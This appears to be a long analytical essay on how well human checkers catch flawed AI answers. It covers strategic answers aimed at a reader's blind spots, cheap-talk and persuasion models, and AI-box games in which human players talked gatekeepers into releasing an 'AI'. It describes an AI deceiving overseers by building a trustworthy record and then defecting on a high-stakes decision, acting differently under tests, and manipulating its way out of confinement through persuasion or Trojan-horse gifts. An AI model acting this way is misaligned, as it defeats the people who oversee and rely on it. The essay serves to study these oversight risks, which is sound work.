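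If honest errors were the only danger, these results would be a reason to remove the mediator from many decisions, or to give her only the parts she judges better than the machine. Keeping her where the machine is more accurate requires another reason, and protection against strategic answers is an obvious candidate.

A person filters honest errors well when they are stronger at the task than the AI. The bird classifiers cut the AI's error rate from 27% to 10%, or by almost two-thirds. At the novices' rates, a check would cut a 10% error rate by about 70%. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists lost accuracy in only 0.6% of observations after seeing the AI's output. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that training strongly protected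 radiology residents from automation bias, though only 20 residents took part.

A skilled reader with time to think can therefore probably remove two-thirds to three-quarters of honest errors. The manager's 2.3% is a realistic best case, but we shouldn't expect it from a reader who is tired or has less knowledge than the system.

### Learning a system's usual mistakes

A mediator can also improve with practice. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants judged whether an AI's answers were correct, with its stated confidence as a guide. Over many trials, they came to accept fewer of its wrong answers and recognise more of its right ones, so m fell and a rose. The novices in *Tool and Trainer?* kept some of what they had learned. When the AI was no longer available, their confidence matched their accuracy slightly better than it did for novices who had never used it.

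Feedback and payment together seem to help people filter a chatbot's errors. In a third experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each correct answer and told them at once whether they had been right. Those who consulted the chatbot then rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often than before, so they had not simply become more suspicious of it. Because the same participants got both the money and the feedback, it isn't clear how much each contributed.

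*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that people given the true answer after each question adjusted their reliance to the assistant's accuracy within a few rounds. The researchers expected this to be harder without feedback, because in real use people usually ask about things they don't know and so are badly placed to notice an error. The consequences of financial or career advice may also take years to appear.

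Experience can also lead people to trust a system too much. In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists learned from ten correct suggestions that the system was reliable, and then made errors by following its wrong ones. A mediator who checks a system carefully for a month, finds no errors and then checks less carefully is doing much the same, though this is reasonable if the month was typical.

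The manager will find out about the mistake in January, when she needs the beds she closed. If the summer average was an honest error, she will miss almost no errors of that kind once she starts asking which months a figure covers.

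## What changes when the answer is chosen to pass the check

A strategic answerer can avoid the checker's question by putting the flaw somewhere the question doesn't cover. The check's protection against honest errors depends on how well the checker spots flaws on average, but a strategic answerer can choose the kind of flaw she is worst at spotting, which she may catch far less often.

Suppose wrong answers about the hospital come in ten kinds, such as bad arithmetic, out-of-date figures and averages over the wrong months. The manager misses 5% of the wrong answers in each of nine kinds. The tenth kind is false assurances about how quickly a closed ward could reopen, and she misses 95% of these because she has never reopened one. If the wrong answers fall evenly across the ten kinds, she misses (9 × 5% + 95%) / 10, or 14%, of them overall.

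Suppose, as before, that 10% of the answers are wrong and she accepts 95% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, she accepts 14 wrong ones and 855 right ones, so about 1.6% of what she accepts is wrong. If the answerer instead puts all 100 wrong answers in the tenth kind, she accepts 95 of them and the same 855 right ones. Then 95 of the 950 answers she accepts are wrong, which is the same 10% she started with, even though she has done a lot of reading and rejected 45 right answers.

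She has no easy way to notice this. When the flaws fell evenly, she rejected 131 answers in every thousand, including 45 good ones. Now she rejects 50, so the answerer seems to her to have improved. Keeping the error rate at 10% is also a generous assumption, because an answerer that picks its flaws can also pick how many to include. If half its answers were wrong in the tenth way, half of those she accepted would be wrong.

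An answerer can find the manager's weak spot without detailed knowledge of her. Suppose it tries a kind of flaw at random and uses it again if she accepts it. A flaw she has accepted once is of the tenth kind with probability 0.95/1.40, or 68%, and she accepts it a second time 66% of the time.

| How the wrong answers fall | Miss rate | Wrong share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly across the ten kinds | 14% | 1.6% |
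| One in ten in her weak spot, the rest evenly | 22% | 2.5% |
| Each repeats a kind that got through once | 66% | 7.2% |
| All in her weak spot | 95% | 10% |

Errors shaped by human approval arise in much the same way, but more slowly. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that AI-written safety research is likely to contain such errors, but they don't measure the effect. Their argument applies mainly to tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

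The manager could protect herself by becoming equally good at catching every kind of flaw. If she missed 14% of each kind, she would do as well as before against honest errors, and an answerer would gain nothing by choosing one kind over another. Even if she missed 30% of each kind, only 3.4% of the answers she accepted would be wrong, whichever kinds the answerer chose. But paying more attention won't make her equally good at all of them, because she lacks the knowledge to catch the tenth kind.

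Testing a mediator on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence of how she will do against a system that picks the questions. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post on the Alignment Forum from the UK AI Security Institute, considers people who are wrong on only a small share of questions, when no one knows which ones. They may rarely get those questions normally, but a trained AI system could steer them so that they get almost nothing else. A commenter asked how anyone could measure the share when many questions have no known answer. The reply was that bigger teams with more expertise and time can get more accurate answers to some of them.

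### Choosing among drafts

Repeated drafting can have a similar effect even if the answerer has no aim and never learns what the reader misses. Suppose the developer who wants his old log files deleted keeps rejecting programs and asking for another until one looks right. He reads each draft with the same care and spots a wrong program 95% of the time, but the task is beyond the answerer, so every draft is wrong. A single draft gets past him with probability 5%. If he is willing to read twenty, the probability that he rejects them all is 0.95 to the power of 20, or 36%, so he ends up with a wrong program 64% of the time.

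The effect on the checker's overall error rate is large because the tasks that need many drafts are mostly the ones the answerer can't do. Suppose the answerer's drafts are always right on nine tasks in ten and always wrong on the tenth, and the checker accepts 95% of right programs. If he sees only one draft per task, about 0.6% of the programs he runs are wrong. If he allows up to twenty, 6.7% are wrong. Per thousand tasks, the extra drafts give him 45 more right programs and 59 more wrong ones.

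Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern with unit tests in place of a human reader. Unit tests run a program on a few inputs and check the results. They drew up to 200 drafts per programming task, took the first that passed, and checked it with a much more thorough set of tests. When they subtracted a penalty for wrong programs that had passed, the best number of drafts was often below ten, even though they didn't count the computing used. For a weak model and a large penalty, it could be zero. Only a better check makes a wrong draft less likely to pass. Redrafting is harmless with a proof checker, which accepts no wrong proofs.

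The 64% is an upper limit because it assumes that the drafts fail independently. If all twenty contain the same flaw, reading them is like reading one draft twenty times, and the probability stays close to 5%. Real drafts fall somewhere in between. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) reports that a small open-weight model had an average success rate of 27% on a set of 128 mathematics problems. If that rate applied to every problem, ten independent tries would solve 96% of them. Using the model's actual rate on each problem, the figure is 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of them.

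Checkers can share weaknesses too. Iyengar looked at 11,015 wrong answers to another set of mathematics problems and the verdicts of eight AI judges. A third of these answers were accepted by at least six of the judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single one raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On a set of science questions, it lowered that share by about a quarter. Human readers may be more independent of each other than these judges were, but a second manager who has also never reopened a ward would still add little protection against the tenth kind of flaw.

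The miss rate of a fixed check also depends on which model writes the answers. Iyengar compared 17 models on a standard set of programming tasks and found that the tasks' unit tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from a weak model, Vicuna-7B, and 31% of those from OpenAI's much stronger GPT-4o. Presumably GPT-4o's mistakes were subtler, and more of them showed up only on inputs that the tests left out.

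### A reader who reasons perfectly

The manager and the developer do badly partly because they judge an answer without taking into account how it was produced. Economists have worked out what happens when readers do take this into account.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a sender who knows something and a receiver who must act on it in a way that affects them both. Economists call this cheap talk, because the messages have no direct effect on either party's payoff and nobody can verify them. The receiver reasons perfectly and knows what the sender wants.

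In the hospital, suppose the answerer knows what share of the ward's nurses the manager should move to the emergency department. The manager considers any share from 0 to 100% equally likely. She wants to move exactly the right share, but the answerer wants her to move 12 percentage points more. If she took its figures at face value, it would add 12 points to each. If she subtracted 12, it would add 24. She therefore can't believe any exact figure, but she can believe a vaguer message. With these numbers, the answerer can credibly tell her only whether the right share is below or above 26%. She then picks the middle of that range and moves either 13% or 63%.

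The line falls at 26% because the answerer then has no reason to lie on either side of it. If the right share is exactly 26%, the answerer wants her to move 38%, which is halfway between the 13% she moves when it says "below" and the 63% she moves when it says "above". If the right share is lower than 26%, it prefers that she move 13%, and if the share is higher, it prefers 63%.

The larger the conflict of interest, the fewer distinctions a sender can convey. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), a benchmark for the honesty of language models whose interests differ from the reader's, gives the exact solutions. A sender who wants 1 point more than the receiver can distinguish seven ranges, one who wants 4 points more can distinguish four, and one who wants 8 more can distinguish three. Once the gap reaches 25 points, the sender can convey nothing. According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare,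 cheap talk can reveal everything when the two want the same thing and is useless when their interests are directly opposed.

The manager is never fooled in this model, but she is less well informed. Her typical error (the root mean square) is 29 points if she gets no answer, 19 points if the answerer wants 12 points more than she does, and 6 points if it wants 1 point more.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) instead lets the sender choose beforehand how to produce the evidence. In its main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she considers the two mistakes equally bad, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Thirty of every hundred defendants are guilty. She would acquit everyone if she had no evidence, and convict those 30 if the evidence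 always revealed the truth.

The prosecutor decides whom to question and which forensic tests to run, and the law requires him to report whatever he finds. His best choice is an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works, so she calculates that a defendant with an incriminating report is guilty with probability one half, and she convicts all 60.

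The judge gets 70 of the 100 verdicts right, convicting all 30 guilty people and acquitting 40 of the 70 innocent ones. She would also have got 70 right by ignoring the prosecutor and acquitting everyone. His investigation therefore did not make her verdicts more accurate, though it led to twice as many convictions as full information would have.

A judge with a higher standard is harder to exploit. If she convicts only when guilt is at least 90% likely, the prosecutor can get at most about 33 convictions, because the 30 guilty defendants must make up at least nine-tenths of those convicted. A hospital manager can do the same calculation. If closures of this kind turn out to be right 30% of the time, and she wants to be 90% sure before approving one, she should approve no more than a third of the proposals. If she approves most of them, either she is too easily convinced or the proposals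 are better than she thought.

The 60% conviction rate depends on the prosecutor committing to a procedure in advance. The judge knows which procedure it is, and the prosecutor can't distort or hide the result. If he could say whatever he liked, he would call every defendant guilty, and she would ignore him and acquit them all. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no other communication game gives the sender a larger gain, so the gain in theirs is an upper limit on what anyone can get out of a reader like this judge.

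They also describe settings where commitment is a fair approximation. A prosecutor in the United States must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and researchers must register a clinical trial before they enrol patients if they want a major journal to consider it. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) reviews weaker conditions. The sender does as well as with commitment if the choice of test is public and the results are verifiable. Under some conditions, a sender with a reputation to maintain does about as well even with messages that nobody can verify.

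### When silence counts as bad news

Sceptical readers can also force a self-interested sender to tell them everything relevant. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a salesman with several pieces of data about his product. He can conceal any of them but can't misreport them, perhaps because a demonstration would expose him. The buyer can tell when he is withholding something and assumes the worst about it. Milgrom proves that the salesman then discloses everything that bears on the purchase.

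In the ward example, suppose the answerer wants the closure and may leave months out of the memo, but any figure it includes must be accurate. If January is missing, the manager assumes that patients filled all twenty beds. An answerer with a January figure of 18 does better to report it, because 18 makes a stronger case for closure than 20. The same is true of any other figure below 20. The answerer therefore leaves January out only if the figure is 20, and then the manager's assumption is correct.

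Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) credit Sanford Grossman with reaching this result independently in 1981, in work on warranties and product quality. They list two assumptions, that everyone knows the sender has the information and that disclosing it costs nothing. The first assumption fails in the manager's case. She doesn't know whether the answerer had the January records, so it might have left January out only because it didn't have them. She also can't treat every gap as damning, since a two-page memo has to leave out nearly everything.

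Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of data. In his solution, the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A manager who could take in only three months of figures would get June, July and August. If she reasoned as Milgrom's buyer does, she would infer that each of the other nine months was at least as busy as the busiest of those three. She wouldn't learn that January reached eighteen beds, but the inference would prompt her to ask about the missing months.

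A natural remedy is to hear from more than one side. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition between informants may be unnecessary when the person deciding is strategically sophisticated and knows both the subject and what the informants want. When she lacks that sophistication or knowledge, competition isn't generally enough. Gentzkow and Kamenica, in their work on competing persuaders, cite a more hopeful result by Milgrom and Roberts, that the truth comes out if, whatever it is, somebody wants it known. At the hospital, that person could be the head nurse of the surgical ward, who remembers what happened in January and doesn't want to lose the beds.

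### Which model fits an AI answer

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats two economic models as the ends of a continuum. In verifiable disclosure, a sender may withhold information but not lie, and in cheap talk, it may lie freely. A single AI answer can contain both kinds of statement. The manager can look up the figure of seven beds, so on that point the answerer is close to Milgrom's salesman. But she can't look up whether the ward could reopen at a day's notice, so that claim is cheap talk.

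Writers on language models disagree about whether to treat the whole answer as cheap talk or as Bayesian persuasion. *Truthful AI Advisors* favours cheap talk, because these systems usually write after seeing the relevant facts and can't bind themselves to a policy that outsiders have verified. *The Compliance Gap* (2026), which concerns AI systems that promise to follow instructions about how to do a task and then don't, favours Bayesian persuasion. It argues that approval training is the designer, like the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, because it shapes the text to win the reader's belief.

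Both are partly right. Training sets most of a model's habits before the manager asks her question, which works rather like commitment. But the judge knows how the prosecutor's investigation works, so she knows that half the people she convicts are innocent. The manager doesn't know the answerer's habits, so she can't discount its memo by the right amount. She may think 1.6% of the answers she accepts are wrong when the true figure is 10%.

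This puts her in a worse position than any of the perfect reasoners. They can lose the benefit of the answers, but on average they never do worse than if they had received none. A real mediator can do worse, because she may act on the answers with more confidence than is justified. If someone told her the true rate was 10%, she would get another opinion before closing anything, and much of the harm would disappear.

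One response is to move AI answers closer to disclosure. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) defines verifiable disclosure for AI as output that users can check independently with as little effort as possible. A memo that listed all twelve months with a link to each record would qualify. But the paper argues that companies can gain more from flattery and cues of trustworthiness, which also raise usage. Grossman and Milgrom's buyers would punish a seller for withholding evidence, but users who can't tell a cue from a disclosure won't punish a company for doing so, so the pressure to disclose is weak.

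### Earning trust and using it once

A mediator who can't inspect how an answerer works usually relies on its record. If the answerer has given the manager 200 right answers in a row, and the next answer comes out of the same process, the mediator can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1.5%. Some writers on oracle AI worry about an answerer that gives right answers to build up this confidence, then uses it once, for the answer that matters most to its aims.

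The record can't rule out that the answerer is waiting for a chance to deceive the checker, because an honest one would have given her the same 200 answers. If she began by thinking there was a 1% chance that it was waiting, she should still think so, even though she has learned a good deal about its competence.

An error rate also counts every answer equally. If each of the 200 right answers saved the hospital £3,000, they saved £600,000 in total. If the next one recommended a closure that cost £2 million, the error rate would be one in 201, or about 0.5%, and the hospital would be £1.4 million worse off overall. Honest errors can also be more common in expensive decisions, because those are often hard, but the AI doesn't hold them back for those decisions.

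The run of good answers may not need to be long. In the mammogram experiment, the radiologists saw only ten correct suggestions before the wrong ones began. Restricting answers to yes or no doesn't rule out strategic answers in principle either, since an oracle could spell out a long plan one bit at a time. But people would have to ask a long series of strange questions to receive the plan, and it is hard to see why they would.

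The main objection is that the scheme requires the answerer to have a lasting aim beyond its current answer, and to care about it enough to pass up 200 smaller opportunities. A system that aims only to do well on the current question gains nothing from trust it could use later, and some oracle designs try to ensure that an oracle has no other aim.

Resetting the oracle between questioners, as Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom propose, helps less than it seems, because a deceptive model doesn't need memory to wait for a high-stakes question. It could treat each question separately, answering correctly when little is at stake and deceptively when a lot is. Every copy would follow the same rule, so a good record would build up even though no copy remembered it. But the model would have to distinguish real high-stakes decisions from tests that imitate them. A single mistake might give it away,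 so the manager would learn more from a few realistic tests with large apparent stakes than from another 200 routine answers.

The people who control an AI can have lasting aims whether or not the AI does. A supplier who controls a hospital's purchasing assistant could let it give good advice for a year, then change the advice in the week of a large contract. A supplier who expects many more contracts has a reason to keep the advice honest, because the hospital would stop buying if it discovered the trick. That reason disappears when a single contract is worth more to the supplier than all the later ones together.

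## The AI-box argument and its critics

A supplier who corrupts a purchasing assistant wants a contract. Writers on oracle AI worry more about a system that wants something for itself, above all its freedom, and that would use a strategic answer to get it. People often tell this as a story about a brilliant prisoner and a weak guard. As an argument, it has five premises:

1. The AI can affect the world only through a person who reads its messages and decides what to do about them.
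2. The AI has preferences about the world, and it could satisfy them better if this person did something she would otherwise refuse to do.
3. Some message, or series of messages, would move her to do it.
4. The AI can find that message.
5. Once she has decided, nothing else stops the result.

If all five are true, the AI gets what it wants, and the box only delays it.

An AI can talk a person into giving way only if some message would persuade them and the AI can find it. A manager might give way to a message that repeated something her late father used to say, but an AI that knows nothing about her father wouldn't know to write it. If no message would persuade her, the AI's skill doesn't help, just as the best player in the world can't beat a careful opponent at noughts and crosses.

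Repeated conversations favor the AI, because a small chance of success in each one adds up, as it did over the developer's many drafts. But a person who has refused fifty times will probably refuse again, and she remembers the earlier attempts even if her colleagues have reset the AI.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom assume very little about what the AI wants. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power, so a system with almost any goal has a reason to seek it. A confined system can act only on the people who talk to it, so manipulating them is its quickest route to power. Even an oracle that doesn't resent its confinement and wants only to answer questions well might realise that it would answer them better with more computers. Whether real systems have goals of this kind is a separate question.

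### Two games in 2002

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, tested part of the argument by playing the AI himself. *AI-Box Experiments* (2002), his message to a mailing list, describes the sort of exchange that led him to try this. One person proposes keeping a new AI in sealed hardware, with a single channel to its programmers, until it convinces them that it is safe. Another replies that a "transhuman" AI, one that thinks faster and better than a human, would make the programmers want to let it out. The first person insists that he can always say no.

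The second then offers him a game over private text chat. One plays the AI, and the other plays the gatekeeper, who may decide in advance to believe whatever he likes. They talk for at least two hours, and if the gatekeeper hasn't let the AI out by the end, the AI player pays him $10.

Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell for $10 in March 2002 and against David McFadzean for $20 in July, and both let him out. Yudkowsky reported that the second game lasted about four hours. The gatekeeper has to listen for only two hours, but the AI player can continue for as long as the gatekeeper keeps talking.

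The players had agreed on only two rules before these games, the two-hour minimum and secrecy. Yudkowsky wrote a full protocol afterwards. The AI player may lie and manipulate, but may not offer or threaten anything real, such as $100 after the game. The gatekeeper may resist by logic, by illogic or by dropping out of character, provided he keeps talking. If he tests something within the story, the AI player decides the result, so a cure for cancer works if the AI player says it does, but the gatekeeper need not care. Neither player may reveal more than the outcome unless both consent. Yudkowsky says he followed the protocol's rules for the AI player in both games and wishes he had specified the gatekeeper's rules beforehand.

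On the same page, he calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

### Later games

Yudkowsky's essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* describes three more games, played after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could talk his way out of the box. They seemed curious rather than convinced that no AI could persuade them, but the money tempted him. He checked that they could afford to lose it, won the first game and lost the next two. Then he stopped, because "I didn't like the person I turned into when I started to lose." He had won three of five games in total.

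Other people have since played the AI. Justin Corwin did so in 26 games with no time limit, against people he had approached himself. According to LessWrong's reference entry *AI Boxing (Containment)*, he got out in many of the games but not all.

A player who writes as Tuxedage reported three wins and three losses, but one win was as gatekeeper, so he won two of his five games as the AI. He lost twice to gatekeepers who had paid $300 to play, with $750 at stake if he won. Before these games, he put his chances at 90% and 85%. If those estimates had been right and the games independent, his chance of losing both would have been 1.5%. However, he gave the first estimate before agreeing to a rule that let the gatekeeper, Alexei, decide the facts of the story.

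Both gatekeepers still came away less sure of themselves. Alexei had given Tuxedage a 2% chance and said afterwards that he had come close to losing a couple of times. He concluded that his inability to think of an argument that would persuade him had been terrible evidence that none could. The other gatekeeper, who was anonymous, had put Tuxedage's chances below 1%. He resisted for five hours, but thought he might well have given in if he hadn't read Tuxedage's accounts of earlier games. This is some evidence that a gatekeeper who knows the general method is harder to persuade.

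In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper*, a software engineer who writes as Datawitch describes losing to a housemate called Ra after about four hours. Datawitch had thought it impossible to lose to anyone of roughly equal ability, and afterwards felt the game had been a "social marathon".

The table lists some of these games with the money at stake.

| AI player | Gatekeeper | What the gatekeeper stood to lose | Result |
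|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Russell, 2002 | $10 | Released |
| Yudkowsky | McFadzean, 2002 | $20 | Released |
| Yudkowsky | Three people who offered large stakes | Up to thousands of dollars | One released, two refused |
| Tuxedage | SoundLogic, 2013 | $40 | Released |
| Tuxedage | Alexei, 2013 | $750 | Refused |
| Tuxedage | Anonymous, 2013 | $750 | Refused |
| Ra | Datawitch | Nothing | Released |

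### Secrecy

Critics most often complain that nobody can read the conversations. *About the AI-Box experiment* (2011), a LessWrong post, argues that the games show only that Yudkowsky can get someone to post a message saying they let the AI out. It suggests that Yudkowsky might have used real threats. As several people replied, the rules forbid this, but outsiders have only the players' word that they followed them.

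Yudkowsky's reason for the secrecy is that people who read the winning argument would say it wouldn't have worked on them and wrongly conclude that they were safe, when the AI player would have tried something else on them. Datawitch's reason is that the players said things they would not want posted, and the conversation would have been different without the expectation of privacy.

These are decent reasons, but the drawback is serious, because we would learn nothing about a real box from some ways of winning. Arepo (2011), in *AI in a box*, passes on a friend's suggestion that the AI player might win by persuading a gatekeeper who worries about AI that a release would alert the public to the danger. The gatekeeper would be acting sincerely, but his reason applies only because a man is playing the AI. With a real AI, the same concern would be a reason to keep the box shut.

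Arepo accepts that this would go against the spirit of the game. Yudkowsky denies violating it, and says in his essay that he used no clever trick and "just did it the hard way". Anyone who trusts him can probably dismiss the suggestion, and it would be odd for so many players to have conspired. But trusting the players is a poor substitute for knowing why the gatekeeper let the AI out.

A commenter on Datawitch's post proposed an easy remedy, in which a trusted third party would read the log and publicly answer a few questions, such as whether the gatekeeper gave in to a bribe or in order to spread the word about AI safety. Other people read the logs of two of Tuxedage's games and confirmed that the players had followed the rules, but they didn't report what sort of argument had worked.

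### Who plays

Yudkowsky's stated policy was to play only against people who actually advocated confining a transhuman AI in a box and who said they couldn't imagine how one could persuade them. Such people already took the idea seriously, and some knew him from the same mailing list. *AI-box experiment*, a hostile wiki article, says more harshly that he won against his own followers and lost to outsiders. Russell Wallace, one of the gatekeepers who beat him, wrote that he had treated release as a serious question but that "at no point was I on the verge of doing it".

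The policy makes sense if the aim is to refute people who say they can't be persuaded, but it makes the results a poor guide to the general public. A commenter on one of Tuxedage's reports wondered whether gatekeepers give in because they take arguments too seriously, a habit most people don't have. That may offer little reassurance, because the people guarding dangerous AI systems would probably be AI company staff, who seem much closer to Yudkowsky's gatekeepers than members of the public are.

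Public reports of games are also probably biased toward AI wins. A gatekeeper who types "no" for two hours has little to write about, and one commenter on Datawitch's post admitted not reporting his own predictable win. Suppose AI players win 5% of games, and players write up every AI win but only one AI loss in ten. Out of 1,000 games, readers would hear of 50 wins and 95 losses, an apparent success rate of 34%.

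To settle the matter, another commenter offered to play gatekeeper against anyone, betting at least $10,000 against their $1,000. An AI player with a better than one-in-eleven chance of winning should accept, but he predicted that nobody would.

### Fictional stakes

The gatekeeper knows that there is no AI and that he loses $10 and perhaps some pride if he lets it out, so critics doubt that he defends the box as he would against a real danger. Hal Finney, another member of the mailing list, raised this within two days of the announcement, though the games had impressed him. He asked what the gatekeepers had imagined would happen if they changed their minds, and suggested that outsiders question them in public beforehand to find out how committed they were. Yudkowsky found this a very interesting point and said he would propose the public questioning next time.

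The record fits the criticism. In the table, the AI player won all four games in which the gatekeeper stood to lose $40 or less, and only one of the five with hundreds or thousands of dollars at stake. But the table leaves out the low-stakes games that gatekeepers won, including one that a commenter on Datawitch's post said he had won easily. Yudkowsky's five games are too few to settle whether the stakes matter. Even if money made no difference, his three wins would include both low-stakes games 30% of the time.

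Datawitch replied that the game is much easier for the gatekeeper than the real task would be. The AI player is only human and has a few hours, while a real gatekeeper might do this as a full-time job. A fictional AI also has little to offer. Its cure for cancer is a line of text, so refusing it harms nobody. A real AI might have a real cure, and then refusing would be hard for good reasons as well as bad ones. The fiction therefore weakens the gatekeeper's motives both to refuse and to agree, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

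### The missing colleagues

Under Yudkowsky's protocol, the gatekeeper can't walk away before the time is up, and he can't have the AI destroyed for arguing. If he asks for a week to think, the AI player may answer that a week has passed. He alone decides whether to release the AI, and he may not talk to real friends or insist that the AI persuade a committee. A sensible organisation would allow or require the precautions that the protocol prevents.

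The ban on delay may matter most. SoundLogic, the gatekeeper who released Tuxedage in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, decided after a fair bit of thought that he no longer endorsed doing so. He described having been in something like a phase of wanting to let the AI out, which had lasted quite a while. A one-week delay before release, during which the gatekeeper could cancel, might well have reversed the result.

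Tuxedage's rules are also harder on the gatekeeper. Yudkowsky's rules let the gatekeeper type "k" after every message without considering it, or read Facebook during the game. Tuxedage banned both as contrary to the spirit of the experiment. The ban makes the game a better test of persuasion, but it also removes the defence that many onlookers said they would use.

Yudkowsky knew that the rules leave out colleagues. On his page, he suggests variants with a committee, including one in which the AI can talk secretly to each member. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2012 paper, had proposed a committee of gatekeepers on the mailing list in July 2002, along with a setting that gave them a stronger motive to keep the AI in. Arepo wanted a group with fiercely opposed beliefs who would all have to agree, so that the AI could not use any single conviction against all of them.

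Prisons are the usual example of how well such arrangements can work. Prisoners presumably argue for their release all the time, and very few talk their way out. In *The AI Box Experiment*, a forum thread begun by Byzantine Laser, the user Arenamontanus relayed this objection from a colleague and explained that a jail is a system, with rules, checks on each decision and penalties for disloyal guards, and that a system is much harder to persuade than a person. Byzantine Laser added that a guard who wanted to help would still have to get the prisoner past another guard at the front door who had no interest in the prisoner. For an AI, this would mean giving control of its outside connections to people who had little or no contact with it.

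Prisons succeed partly because prisoners are no cleverer than their guards and have little to offer them. Another user in the same thread pointed out that a box also has to let something useful through, since anyone who only wants to keep an AI contained can store it on a disk and never run it. He suggested treating the person who talks to the AI like a prison therapist, who meets the inmates but never holds the keys. Arenamontanus replied that freeing an AI needn't involve keys. The person could do it by running a program on a connected computer or following harmless-looking advice, so each session would let the AI out a little.

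### From a human player to a superhuman one

Yudkowsky claimed less for the games than some of his readers have. When a critic on the mailing list asked what the games could prove, he answered that people kept saying they couldn't imagine anything an AI could say that would convince them, and that the point of the AI-Box experiment "is to show that they are wrong."

A handful of wins is enough for this purpose. When a gatekeeper who was certain he would not let the AI out does so anyway, everyone else who relies on the same certainty has a reason to doubt it. These wins don't establish how often people give in, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

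A stronger claim is that if a human can sometimes talk a gatekeeper into releasing the AI, a far more capable AI would nearly always succeed. This seems plausible for a gatekeeper who came close to losing. For one who was never tempted, it depends on whether any message could get him to give in. A commenter on one of Tuxedage's reports compared the task to convincing a two-year-old who hates you to eat his vegetables. The adult is far more intelligent and may still fail, because the child isn't listening to reasons. But adults also use other means with small children, such as distracting them or hiding the vegetables in a sauce, and a capable AI wouldn't have to rely on reasons either.

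The AI also needs to know something about its gatekeeper. Colin Hales objected on the mailing list that an AI able to understand its jailer well enough to argue its way out would never have been in the box. Yudkowsky mostly agreed, but noted that some people proposed to expose an AI to the outside world during training and confine it afterwards. Language models are closer to this arrangement, and cutting one off from the internet doesn't remove what it has learned about people from its training text.

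### Tricks and gifts don't count

Even if every game had a public transcript and a frightened gatekeeper, the rules would still exclude some escape routes. Yudkowsky counts a win only if the gatekeeper really and voluntarily decides to let the AI go. Tricking him into typing "you are out" doesn't count. Neither does getting him to accept a blueprint for a device that builds things atom by atom, or a supposedly read-only internet connection, though a real AI could use either to escape.

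*I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* is a report by a player who lost after two hours and twenty minutes. The gatekeeper behaved like a bureaucrat, saying that the law forbade a test or that he had to check with somebody, and everything took three times as long. He never released the AI, but he gave it access to the medical databases of 500 hospitals and round-the-clock video from people's phones, and he let it release nanobots (microscopic robots) of its own design into the atmosphere. The AI player agreed that in real life this would amount to being out of the box.

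The people who discussed this game disagreed about how worrying it was. One thought a real AI would be far more likely to use trickery than persuasion, and hoped researchers weren't working on persuasion just because it was the more interesting problem. Another suggested that the nanobots could contain a small flaw that the engineers who approved them would never notice, and that killed some useful bacterium. A third didn't accept that an AI could sneak anything it liked past its operators, because engineers have long experience of analysing blueprints and programs. They were arguing about how well a person can check what an AI hands over. The game provides no evidence on that, because the person playing the AI just declares that the nanobots work.

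Unlike the mediator, the gatekeeper knows before the game starts which act is wrong, so he needs only the resolve not to do it. He can win by refusing everything. If the hospital manager rejects every memo, her miss rate is zero, but she also loses all the good advice and might as well not have the answerer. She has to accept some answers and reject others, and nobody tells her which of them is the equivalent of opening the box. Someone with enough resolve to win the game every time could still sign the rota that closes the ward in January.

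Conversely, someone who would give in to an AI's moving plea for freedom might be very good at asking which months an average covers. So both the wins and the losses are weak evidence of how often people miss misleading answers.

One of Yudkowsky's variants comes closer to a human check on AI answers. The AI could also win by getting the gatekeeper to accept a Trojan horse, a gift with a hidden danger, and a third party would read the chat and decide whether this had happened. He warned that it would take much more time and left it for others to try. The bureaucratic gatekeeper would presumably have lost under that rule. Sandberg considered trying the ordinary experiment on his role-playing group but feared it might be too easy, because at their last session they had accepted a proposal from a posthuman with a bad reputation.

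### The premises that are still open

The AI-box games give modest support to the claims that some message would persuade a person who feels sure of herself, at least when she has little to lose by giving in, and that a clever human can find that message in a few hours. The games don't measure how common such people are or how much further a machine could sway them. Controlled trials with many participants and published conversations can measure both.

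The games did not test whether anything else would have stopped the result, because their rules removed the colleagues, delays and independent tests that might have done so. The argument also assumes that the AI acts only through a person, but that restriction is the builders' choice, and they have already dropped it for coding agents that run their own programs. The remaining premise is that the AI has preferences about the world. The games guaranteed this by casting a human who badly wanted to get out, but a system that has learned to answer questions may want nothing from its reader.

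## What could make an answerer strategic

An answerer wants nothing from its reader only if it has no aims of its own and nobody has given it theirs. Some people have proposed building such systems, and researchers have looked for signs of aims in the models that companies already sell. But training on human approval can push even a system without aims toward answers whose flaws readers overlook.

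### Tools without goals

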